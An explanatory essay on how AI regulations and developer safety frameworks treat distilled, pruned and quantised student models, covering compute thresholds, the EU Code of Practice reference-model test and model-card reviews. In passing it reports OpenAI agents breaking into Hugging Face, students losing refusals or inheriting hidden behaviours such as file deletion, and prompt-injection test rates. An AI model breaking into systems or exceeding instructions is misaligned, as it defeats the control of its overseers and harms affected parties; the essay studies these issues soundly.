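A student model can take little compute to train even if its teacher took an enormous amount, which raises the question of whether the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total. DLA Piper told its clients that anyone who distils or quantises a model has to count the FLOP that went into the original.

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines lists several kinds of compute that "need not be included" in a model's cumulative total. One of them is "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", where the parent is the teacher. The exclusion also applies when a model serves as its own teacher.

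DLA Piper's reading does fit quantised models, because when a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts. By the same rule, the teacher's compute should count towards a student that starts from the teacher's pruned weights. It makes more sense to apply the exclusion for parents only to what the teacher contributed as a teacher, and still count the compute behind the student's starting weights, though the exclusion could seem to cover both.

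The Commission treats running the teacher differently from training it. If the teacher generates training data that the developer keeps private, the compute used to generate it counts towards the 10^25 threshold, including the compute for outputs the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the data are publicly available, none of this compute counts, because it may be impossible to tell the generated text apart from other public text.

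The annex doesn't mention a teacher that only computes probabilities for text that the student or someone else wrote. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so these calculations probably count too.

For the lower threshold of 10^23, the total includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own weights. Compute used to generate the training data doesn't count, whether or not the data are public.

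### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It then trains a student with 8 billion parameters from random weights on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 1 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer keeps the best fifth for the student's training. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on one takes about 6 because it also requires computing how to adjust the weights.

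| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Counts towards the student's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Teacher writing the data | 2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | No |

The student's own training exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so it is a general-purpose model. Its cumulative total is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. The student's class therefore depends on whether one follows DLA Piper's summary or the annex.

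Small changes in how the developer works can also move the student from one class to the other:

- If the teacher writes 10 trillion tokens to get the same fifth of a trillion good ones, the writing alone takes 10^25 FLOP and the student crosses the threshold.
- If the developer publishes all the text that the teacher wrote, the writing no longer counts and the total falls to 7.2 × 10^23, although the student is exactly the same.
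- If the student starts as a pruned copy of the teacher, the teacher's 6 × 10^25 FLOP probably count, and it crosses the threshold however small it is.
- If another company takes an existing 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on the 200 billion tokens that the developer kept, the modification uses 1.3% of the original's compute. On the one-third criterion, nobody becomes the provider of a new model.

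These totals don't measure what the student can do. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and distillation makes the proxy worse, because its purpose is to reach a given level of ability with less training. OpenAI's study of cyber skills is one reason to worry about this for dangerous abilities in particular. Under the Act, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class, whatever its compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But someone has to notice the student first, because only a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission. It must do so within two weeks of knowing that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

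### Why a shared class is not a shared clearance

One decision under these rules resembles a clearance. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer with a small student made from a pruned teacher might well make this argument, since the student would be much less capable than its compute suggests.

The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's size, training data and training methods. The Commission regards a dangerous model behind a good filter as still having systemic risk, which the provider is managing. A developer therefore could not show that its student has no systemic risk by pointing to the teacher's classifiers, even if it had reinstalled them.

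If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The decision depends on the facts in the application, and the provider has to notify the Commission again if those facts change substantially. The decision does not cover a student that counts as a new model. It might cover one that counts as the same model, but only while the facts still hold, and a round of distillation that makes the model much better at programming could easily change them.

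By contrast, the obligations attached to the systemic-risk class can apply to a student automatically, either because it is legally the same model as its teacher or because it is a heavily modified version of a model already in the class. The teacher's completed risk assessment does not automatically count as the student's. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, sets separate conditions for when a provider may rely on a comparison with a reviewed model.

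### High-risk systems and their conformity assessments

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are closer to a traditional approval. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes an outside body carries out the assessment and issues a certificate. The assessment covers a whole system built for a particular purpose, and the AI model is one part of that system.

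A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to someone else's system becomes its provider.

A recruitment company might replace the large model in its ranking software with a distilled student. The original assessment may still hold if it covered this replacement and the student performs within the assessment's limits. If nobody had planned for the replacement and the student ranks older applicants lower than the teacher did, the company would need a new assessment. In both cases, the fact that the student learned from the approved model matters only as part of the evidence about how the student behaves.

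These rules were postponed in July 2026 and will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products. Mayer Brown notes that systems already in service by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Switching an older system to a distilled model could therefore make a first assessment necessary.

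### California and New York

The two leading American state laws focus on a much smaller group of models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

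New York's RAISE Act originally went further and also covered students of frontier models when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the law defined knowledge distillation as a supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". It covered a student only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

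This definition would have been hard to apply. It didn't cover a student as large as its teacher, and it didn't specify how similar their capabilities had to be. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher on one test and fell well short on two others, so a lawyer could have argued either way. The cost limit would also have excluded most fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, so the provision would mainly have affected companies that distil during a large pre-training run. Still, it classified a student by its teacher, which neither state's law now does.

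Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that removed the distillation provision. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the new definition comes almost word for word from California's. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the definition now depends only on compute. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

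How this affects a student depends on its starting weights:

| Student of a teacher trained with 10^27 operations | Frontier model in California and New York? |
|---|---|
| Trained from random weights with 10^25 operations | No |
| Built on another company's model, 10^25 operations in total | No |
| Built on the teacher's own weights | Probably yes, because the original training run counts |
| Same as the first, under New York's 2025 version | Yes, if it was smaller, similarly capable and cost more than $5 million to distil |

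Unlike the EU's guidelines, the state definitions don't mention the compute a teacher uses to generate training data, so a developer could argue that it isn't part of the student's training. Even with that compute included, only a very large distillation project would reach 10^26 operations.

Someone who lightly modifies a frontier model may also fall outside New York's law. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier threshold. A small company that fine-tunes a frontier model with public weights would have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

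Even a model that meets the definition receives no approval that a student could inherit. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers such things as intended uses and restrictions, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's original law also required yearly independent audits and prohibited the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed both requirements. A student needs a report only if it is above the threshold, and then it needs its own even if its teacher already had one, unless it counts as an insubstantial modification of that teacher.

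MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the state's financial regulator, which will oversee the law, may consider additional reporting requirements. The regulator could still ask large developers to list the models distilled from their frontier models, for example, but it probably could not restore by regulation a definition that the legislature deleted.

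### China's filing requirement

Of these jurisdictions, China comes closest to approving AI services in advance. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 services had completed its generative AI filing by the end of 2024.

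A company whose application directly calls an already filed model can take a lighter route and register with the Administration's local office. In 2024, 105 applications were registered this way. The new service can benefit from the existing filing in this limited sense because the filed model still generates the responses.

A distilled student answers users with its own weights, without calling its teacher. A public service that runs on a student therefore seems to need its own full filing, even if the same company made both models and the teacher already has a filing. The Interim Measures don't mention distillation, so this is an inference from how the two routes work.

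Assessing a distilled model separately would also make sense because the assessment tests refusals. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. CTGT's student did not pick up its DeepSeek teacher's political refusals, so it would be a poor candidate for coverage under the teacher's filing.

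### Distillation without the teacher's consent

American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of large-scale adversarial distillation, the covert copying of another company's model. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on the practice in September 2026. China denies the accusations.

Members of Congress want to punish the companies responsible. The BLADE Act, which Senator Bill Hagerty promoted in August 2026, would require the executive branch to identify and publicly list the foreign entities behind such campaigns. According to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), Hagerty called the practice intellectual property theft that threatens national and economic security.

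The student cannot inherit an approval in such a case, because its maker never held one. A maker that puts the student on the EU market is responsible for it like any other company that trains or modifies a model.

The EU's compute rules are the same when a company distills a model without the consent of the teacher's developer. The compute used to train the teacher still doesn't count, but the compute used to generate privately collected answers still counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. That compute could be hard to estimate for a company that doesn't know how large the teacher is or how much hidden reasoning went into each answer. The European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be within 30% of the true figure, but even that may be difficult for a company that sees only the finished text.

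Critics of unauthorised distillation also argue that the resulting models have no safeguards. The student does lack the teacher's filters and account checks, but whether it refuses harmful requests depends on its starting model and any safety training its maker adds. Models distilled with permission can also lack safeguards, as the students that DeepSeek made from its own R1 show.

Lack of consent from the teacher's developer matters to safety mainly because the student's maker usually can't obtain the teacher's token probabilities, safety data or classifiers. The maker might still build a safe model, but it would have to produce the safeguards and the evidence that they work itself.

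Intellectual property and safety therefore need different remedies. A public list of offending companies might discourage copying, but it wouldn't show how their models respond to a request for help with a cyberattack. A licence to use the teacher's answers would settle the complaint about copying, but it wouldn't show how the models respond either.

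## The EU Code of Practice test for relying on a reviewed model

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer skip parts of a new model's safety review if the model compares well enough with an earlier one. The new model is then called a "similarly safe or safer model", and the earlier one is its "safe reference model". This is the closest the EU's rules for general AI models come to letting a student benefit from its teacher's approval. But the test doesn't mention distillation, and having learned from the reference model doesn't count toward passing, so the student's developer still has to show that the two compare well.

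The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories of the voluntary Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this test.

That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's most advanced class. Most students fall outside this class, so they have no such review to shorten. The test matters for very large students and for students that are in the class because they contain their teacher's weights.

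The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the official text. Before releasing a model in this class, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they aren't. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory applies the comparison test to each risk separately, so a student model could pass the test for manipulation but fail it for cyberattacks.

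Each comparison is between two specific versions, so a developer can presumably compare a student with its teacher even where the law treats both as versions of one model.

### Choosing a reference model

Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for a safe reference model. First, the model must either have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full assessment. If it qualifies through the assessment, its developer must have found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received its Model Report, which describes the assessment.

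Second, the signatory that wants to rely on the model must have "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (such as the tools it can use). The Code presumes this visibility for a signatory's own models, and for models where the signatory has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.

Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. A serious incident involving the model could provide such grounds.

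The reference model can belong to another company, and it doesn't have to be the student's teacher or any relation of it.

### Comparing the student with the reference

Appendix 2.2 first requires the signatory to write risk scenarios for how the student might cause harm, such as a small criminal group using it to break into a hospital's network. The student fails the test if the signatory foresees a scenario materially different from those for the reference model.

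Even a student much weaker than its teacher might fail the test if the developer releases it differently. For example, if the teacher runs only on the developer's servers but anyone can download the student, criminals could fine-tune the student to remove its refusals and run it where nobody monitors them.

The signatory then runs light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk. The student's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in the risk.

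The condition covers every relevant score, so a lower average isn't enough. If the Code had applied to DeepSeek's smallest student, with GPT-4o as the reference and competition mathematics among the benchmarks, the student would have failed on mathematics despite being weaker overall.

The benchmarks may be light-weight, but the signatory still has to run them properly. The Code's standards for evaluations include elicitation, a serious effort to bring out what a model can do. Testers should at least match the methods available to the people likely to misuse the model, for example by adjusting how much computation the model uses to answer. This is sensible because in OpenAI's cyber study, the amount of computation determined which student looked more capable. The signatory also has to give its testers the means to find refusals that artificially lower a score. Otherwise, a student that declines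 half the cyber questions could look much weaker than it is.

Finally, there must be "no known differences" in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the student is materially riskier than the reference.

The signatory has to allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when it judges visibility, benchmark scores and known differences. This partly conflicts with the permission to overlook small increases. If both models score 40% on a short benchmark, the student could actually be several points better, so a cautious developer would want it to score clearly lower. The Code gives no figure for the safety margin or for what counts as a small increase, so signatories have to work out both themselves.

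### What a passing model is spared

The exemptions mostly concern outsiders' access to the model and to information about it.

| Duty | Other models in the systemic-risk class | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders (Appendix 3.5) | Required, unless an early search finds no qualified evaluators | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Required, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
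| New Model Report every six months (Measure 7.6) | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model passes for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Not required |

If all of a developer's models pass, it also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing these risks.

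The rest of the chapter still applies. The developer needs a framework, and METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a framework template with a separate heading for the comparison. The developer must also decide whether the student's risks are acceptable, install suitable safeguards, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. The chapter does not expressly exempt the developer from doing its own evaluations, although it allows some reuse of earlier work.

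A signatory does not have to repeat parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate. The literal wording favors a student that legally counts as the same model as its teacher over one that counts as a new model. The preamble is worded more broadly, so a developer could argue for reusing the teacher's assessment in either case.

Many student models will also be exempt from the Code's security commitment, which covers protection against theft. The exemption applies to any model less capable than at least one model with public weights, whether or not the signatory has a safe reference model.

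The developer decides for itself whether a model is similarly safe or safer, and it can rely on that claim without prior approval. It explains in the Model Report how the two models meet each condition. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late and provide an interim version in the meantime. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model but can leave out the section that justifies the comparison, so the AI Office might first see that justification three weeks after release.

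The AI Office can still challenge the claim afterwards. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### When the reference model loses its status

A model can stop being a safe reference, for example because new tests suggest that its risks are unacceptable. A signatory that relied on it then has six months either to find another safe reference model that the student compares well with or to put the student through everything the exemption let it skip.

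Suppose a company relied on comparisons with one teacher to release five students. In March, researchers discover that the teacher gives useful help with attacks on power grids, so it no longer qualifies as a reference for cyber risk. By September, the company must either find another reference for each student or arrange outside evaluations and access for all five and complete any reports and public summaries it had skipped.

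The six-month rule doesn't itself require the company to withdraw the students in the meantime, but other duties may require it to act sooner. A serious incident or near miss involving the teacher is a reason to update the students' Model Reports within a reasonable time, because the Code counts a reference model and the models that rely on it as "similar models". If the company then finds that a student's risks are unacceptable, it has to restrict, fix or withdraw that student.

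A fault in the reference model is a stronger warning about the student when the reference model is also its teacher. Teachers can pass on behaviors that don't visibly appear in the training data, as the experiments with number lists and file deletion found. The comparison would not reveal such a fault, because a fault in both models would not show up as a difference between them. Yet the deadline is six months whether the new model is a student of the faulty model or an unrelated model with similar scores.

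Small increases in capability could also add up over several generations. A student that has passed the test may later become a reference model, if its shortened review counts as the "full" assessment that Appendix 2.1 requires. Each new student might score one point higher than the last on a cyber benchmark, and the developer might reasonably dismiss each increase as minor. The fifth student would then score five points above the original reference, although nobody had compared the two. A careful developer would keep comparing new students with the original.

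### From derived models to similar models

An earlier version of the test depended on where a model came from. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told signatories to consider "safe originator models" when analysing risks and provided for "safely derived models". Hugging Face, which hosts many public-weight models, welcomed the measure in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025) because it avoided duplicating work on derived models.

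By July, the Code had replaced the "originator" model with a "reference" model, and none of the final conditions concerns what a model was derived from. A developer can therefore use the test for a student whose teacher nobody has reviewed, as long as some other model can serve as the reference. A student of a reviewed model still has to pass the same comparison as any other model.

The drafters probably made this change because descent from a safe model is a poor proxy for safety, as the studies of lost refusals suggest. One of the principles in the third draft was that measures should be hard to circumvent and avoid unnecessary proxies. Benchmarks are also proxies, but they measure the student itself.

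The exemption from outside assessment also became more specific. Under the third draft, a developer needed independent assessors before release unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". Under the final text, a developer can do without them only if the model has passed the comparison or a proper search has found nobody qualified.

The drafters justify lighter treatment for some models by proportionality, a principle they were already refining in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In the third draft, they explained that a measure should be suitable and necessary for its purpose without being excessively burdensome. The final preamble applies this principle to repeated reviews, so scrutiny should match the risk and signatories "need not duplicate assessments" that are still appropriate.

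The expected number of models strengthens this argument. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of sufficient time to evaluate a model for most risks. If qualified evaluators are scarce, it makes sense for them to concentrate on models that can do something new.

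This is a good argument about capability, but a cheap student can add risk without being more capable than its teacher, because it may reach many more users. The Code lists the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. No benchmark measures that number, so a signatory would have to consider it under the scenarios or the "other reasonable grounds".

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared AI models to car engines in response to the third draft. She said regulators set safety standards for engines and don't certify every vehicle built with one. The comparison works well for products that use the teacher. A student has different weights, so it is closer to a new engine designed to match an old one's performance, and on Marcus's reasoning it would need its own test.

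### A developer that distils its own model

A hypothetical developer called Alder has a large model that completed the full assessment in early 2026. Alder prunes the model, uses distillation to repair the damage, and plans to offer the resulting student through the same online service. The student contains the teacher's weights and is in the systemic-risk class.

The teacher qualifies as a safe reference model because it has been through the assessment, Alder built it and so has the necessary visibility into it, and nothing has happened since to cast doubt on it. Alder foresees no new way for the student to cause a large cyberattack, and then runs its benchmarks.

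| Test | Teacher (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 84 | 76 |
| Programming | 71 | 66 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | 38 | 31 |
| Harmful compliance rate on cyber requests | 2 | 9 |

The student passes the benchmark condition, since it scores lower on all three tests of capability, as a smaller student usually will.

The last row is the problem. The benchmark condition doesn't cover refusals, but once Alder has measured them, it knows of a difference in propensity and has to decide whether that difference could materially increase the risk. The student helps with harmful requests more than four times as often, although its help is probably less useful because it is worse at finding vulnerabilities. If Alder can't show that the student's lower skill outweighs its greater willingness to help, the student fails for cyber risk. Alder could then repeat the safety training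 and test again.

If Alder had instead never measured the student's refusals, it would know of no difference, and the student might pass. The wording "no known differences" therefore favors a developer that doesn't check for differences.

Other parts of the Code limit this advantage. Alder has to allow a safety margin for what it doesn't know. The published studies in which students lost their refusals might also count as reasonable grounds to suspect that this student has lost them too. Alder's own evaluations must test the safeguards under attack, to the extent that its decision to release the model depends on them. But Alder can justify testing the safeguards less thoroughly if it argues that the student is safe mainly because it is weak.

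A refusal benchmark alongside the capability benchmarks would fill most of this gap at little extra cost.

### A company that distils through an API

A second invented company, Birch, pays for access to Alder's large model through an API, which lets software send requests and receive answers. Birch already has its own model, Birch 1, which has completed the full assessment. Birch trains Birch 1 further on millions of answers from Alder's model and calls the result Birch 2. Both of Birch's models are in the systemic-risk class.

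Birch wants to use Alder's model as the reference. The model has had a full assessment, and it doesn't matter that another company did it. But Birch can't meet the visibility condition. It doesn't have the weights, so it can't rely on the presumption. It could try to argue that it knows enough anyway, but an API reveals little about a model's design or safeguards. For example, when Alder's service declines a request, Birch can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

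Running more benchmarks through the API wouldn't solve this, because Birch could measure the capabilities of Alder's product very accurately and still know too little about what keeps it safe. Alder's full Model Report would help, but it goes to the AI Office, and Birch would see at most a public summary. Alder could agree to share the report and the weights under a contract, though few companies would do that for a competitor.

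Birch has full visibility into Birch 1, but can't use it as the reference model if Birch 2 scores higher on the benchmarks. Birch 2 will score higher if the answers Birch bought from Alder improved the model as intended. Alder's model is strong enough to serve as the reference, but Birch can't see into it.

Birch can still release Birch 2, but only after the full assessment, including the search for independent evaluators. This seems right whether or not Alder allowed the copying, because Birch lacks the information that would make a shorter review reasonable.

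### Older reference models and the loss of outside checks

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never had the Code's full assessment. When the Code came out, the chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in the systemic-risk class. All three were already on the market, which is enough to meet the first condition.

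The drafters presumably didn't want companies to have to reassess every existing model before using the test. Developers had also reviewed many of these models under their own policies. Still, as the Future of Life Institute notes, models released before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply with the Act until 2 August 2027. A student released in 2026 could therefore avoid outside evaluation by being compared with a model that had never been evaluated by outsiders.

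The weakness is greater for refusals than for capabilities. An older model's benchmark scores set a fixed upper limit for the student, which becomes less useful to developers as new students get stronger. But if the older model often fulfils harmful requests, the student can too without being riskier than its reference. The only protection is the condition that there must be no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable, and the signatory itself judges whether that condition is met.

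If the signatory judges wrongly, few other people can notice. Passing the test removes the independent evaluation, the free access for researchers after release and the public summary, the main ways outsiders could discover that a student refuses less than its teacher. The AI Office still receives the developer's justification and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It can ask for more samples, but only from evaluations the developer ran, so a developer that never tested refusals has no refusal samples to send.

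## What developers do when they release a smaller model

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer decide for itself whether a new model compares well enough with a reviewed one. Large developers also make such decisions under their own safety frameworks, which set levels of dangerous capability and the protections required at each level. They report the results in a system card or model card when they release a model. In several cards from 2025 and 2026, developers used evidence from a larger model to argue that a smaller one lacked some dangerous capability, but they still tested how the smaller model responded to harmful requests.

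### What triggers a new review

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three fields: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High capability level and a Critical level above it. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cites the April 2025 version. Under that version, a new or updated model needs a review if it could plausibly reach a level whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. The framework's examples include distilled models with unexpectedly large increases in capability. A teacher's pass therefore doesn't exempt its student, but OpenAI has to run some tests to notice an unexpected increase.

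OpenAI tightened its procedures after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards each time.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in method. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered a full assessment.

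Google DeepMind made a comparable judgement about Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 2026, based on its finding that the model showed no material gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been reviewed. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework applies to "Frontier AI". Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a small model released in August 2026, says Glimmer falls outside that definition because it is "generally less capable than Muse Spark", a larger Meta model.

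These rules apply mainly when capability increases. A student that is weaker than its teacher and refuses less would not trigger most of them, so whether anyone retests its refusals depends largely on the company's ordinary release practice.

### Which tests developers repeat

| Smaller model | Evidence about dangerous capabilities | Evidence about refusals and other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, July 2025 | Argument from Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | New tests |
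| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | New tests | New tests |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | New tests in chemistry and biology, argument from Muse Spark 1.0 in other fields | New tests |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Same cyber rating as the larger GPT-6 Astra | New tests |

Google and Meta say they distil models of this kind. The Claude and GPT models are smaller or cheaper relatives of a larger model, so a reviewer faces a similar situation whether or not the developer distilled them.

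A separate review can benefit a small model by showing that it needs lighter protections than a larger one. Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 4.5 posed only limited risks of helping someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and released it under AI Safety Level 2 protections. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 have the stricter Level 3 protections. If Anthropic had applied Sonnet's review to Haiku, it would presumably have kept those stricter protections.

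### Meta's review of a distilled model

Muse Glimmer is the clearest recent case of a developer reviewing a model that it openly describes as distilled. Meta published the weights on 10 August 2026, the same day that Hugging Face published *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can write code, use tools and do long tasks offline on a well-equipped home computer. Meta considered it exempt from the framework, but the company's preparedness team assessed it "as a matter of prudence".

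Meta ran new chemistry and biology tests on Glimmer, which scored about as well as other models of its size. On all six benchmarks, it scored below Kimi K3, a larger model with public weights. The gaps ranged from 1.7 points, on a test of laboratory protocols, to 17.4 points. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because people could already download a stronger model. This argument compares Glimmer with publicly available models and does not rely on its teacher.

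Meta inferred Glimmer's rating of "moderate or lower" for cybersecurity and loss of control from its teacher, Muse Spark 1.0. The teacher had that rating in both fields, and Glimmer is "broadly weaker". This kind of inference only works if the teacher's own rating was low enough, which may be why Meta didn't use it for chemistry and biology.

The inference is more convincing for cybersecurity than for loss of control. A weaker model will usually be worse at breaking into computer networks. But Glimmer is built for programming and tool use, and it solved 76% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a direct cyber test would have been worth running. Loss of control depends partly on how a model tends to behave, and a student can be weaker than its teacher but more likely to exceed its instructions.

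The comparison also assumes that testers can measure Glimmer's full ability. Its card includes a warning that the model produces no answer and no error message if it runs out of space while reasoning. A test records this as a wrong answer, so a tester who gave Glimmer too little space would underestimate its ability.

Meta trained Glimmer to behave safely rather than relying on it to inherit refusals from its teacher, Muse Spark. The training used examples of safe behaviour, then reinforcement learning that penalised violations of Meta's safety policies. Meta tested Glimmer for harmful content, misuse of private information and vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one prompt-injection test, 28.4% of attacks succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, both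 of similar size. The card gives no figure for Muse Spark on this test, so readers can't tell whether Glimmer is more or less resistant than its teacher.

Meta ran some of its tests on Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs. People who download the weights don't have those filters unless they install them, as Meta recommends. Many will also run one of the quantised versions, which Meta compressed to about 4 bits per weight. Compression lowered average accuracy across 15 common benchmarks by 0.2% in one version and 1.0% in the other, but accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model still refuses the requests it should.

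Meta has also done partial reviews for close relatives of Muse Spark. Muse Spark Contemplating coordinates several agents and reasons for longer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers only "a targeted subset" of the original assessments, chosen for their relevance to these new features. For the next version, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* concentrates on the model's increased affordances and uses the earlier model's results as a baseline where they exist. This seems a sensible way to shorten a student model's review too, provided the developer treats the student's different weights as one of the changes to assess.

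### OpenAI's cheaper models

OpenAI has recently placed its smaller models in the same risk category as its largest one. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models released in July 2026: Sol, then the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Terra and Luna were weaker than Sol, but OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

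The following month, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna to replace the older GPT-5.5 Instant, but kept the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports a new assessment that again rated both models High, after which the company applied the same safeguards as before. Basing that decision on a new rating was more cautious than assuming that the old one still held.

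Models with the same capability rating can differ widely in how often they refuse requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of Sol, to find and exploit software flaws for vetted security professionals. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the model's cyber capability again and gave it the same rating as Sol, High but not Critical. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login system, while the standard GPT-5.6 with its guardrails completed 1.5%. OpenAI intended this difference, and some of it may come from guardrails outside the weights.

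In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October at a tenth of the price. OpenAI rated Terra Critical too and kept the protections it had built for Astra.

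Terra is clearly weaker than Astra at some tasks. It solved about half of the problems in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and according to Help Net Security, OpenAI recommends Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol for the most complex coding. Terra's low price did not mean that its risk was low. The argument that Google DeepMind and Meta used would not have shown that either, because a model can be weaker than one at the Critical level and still be at that level itself.

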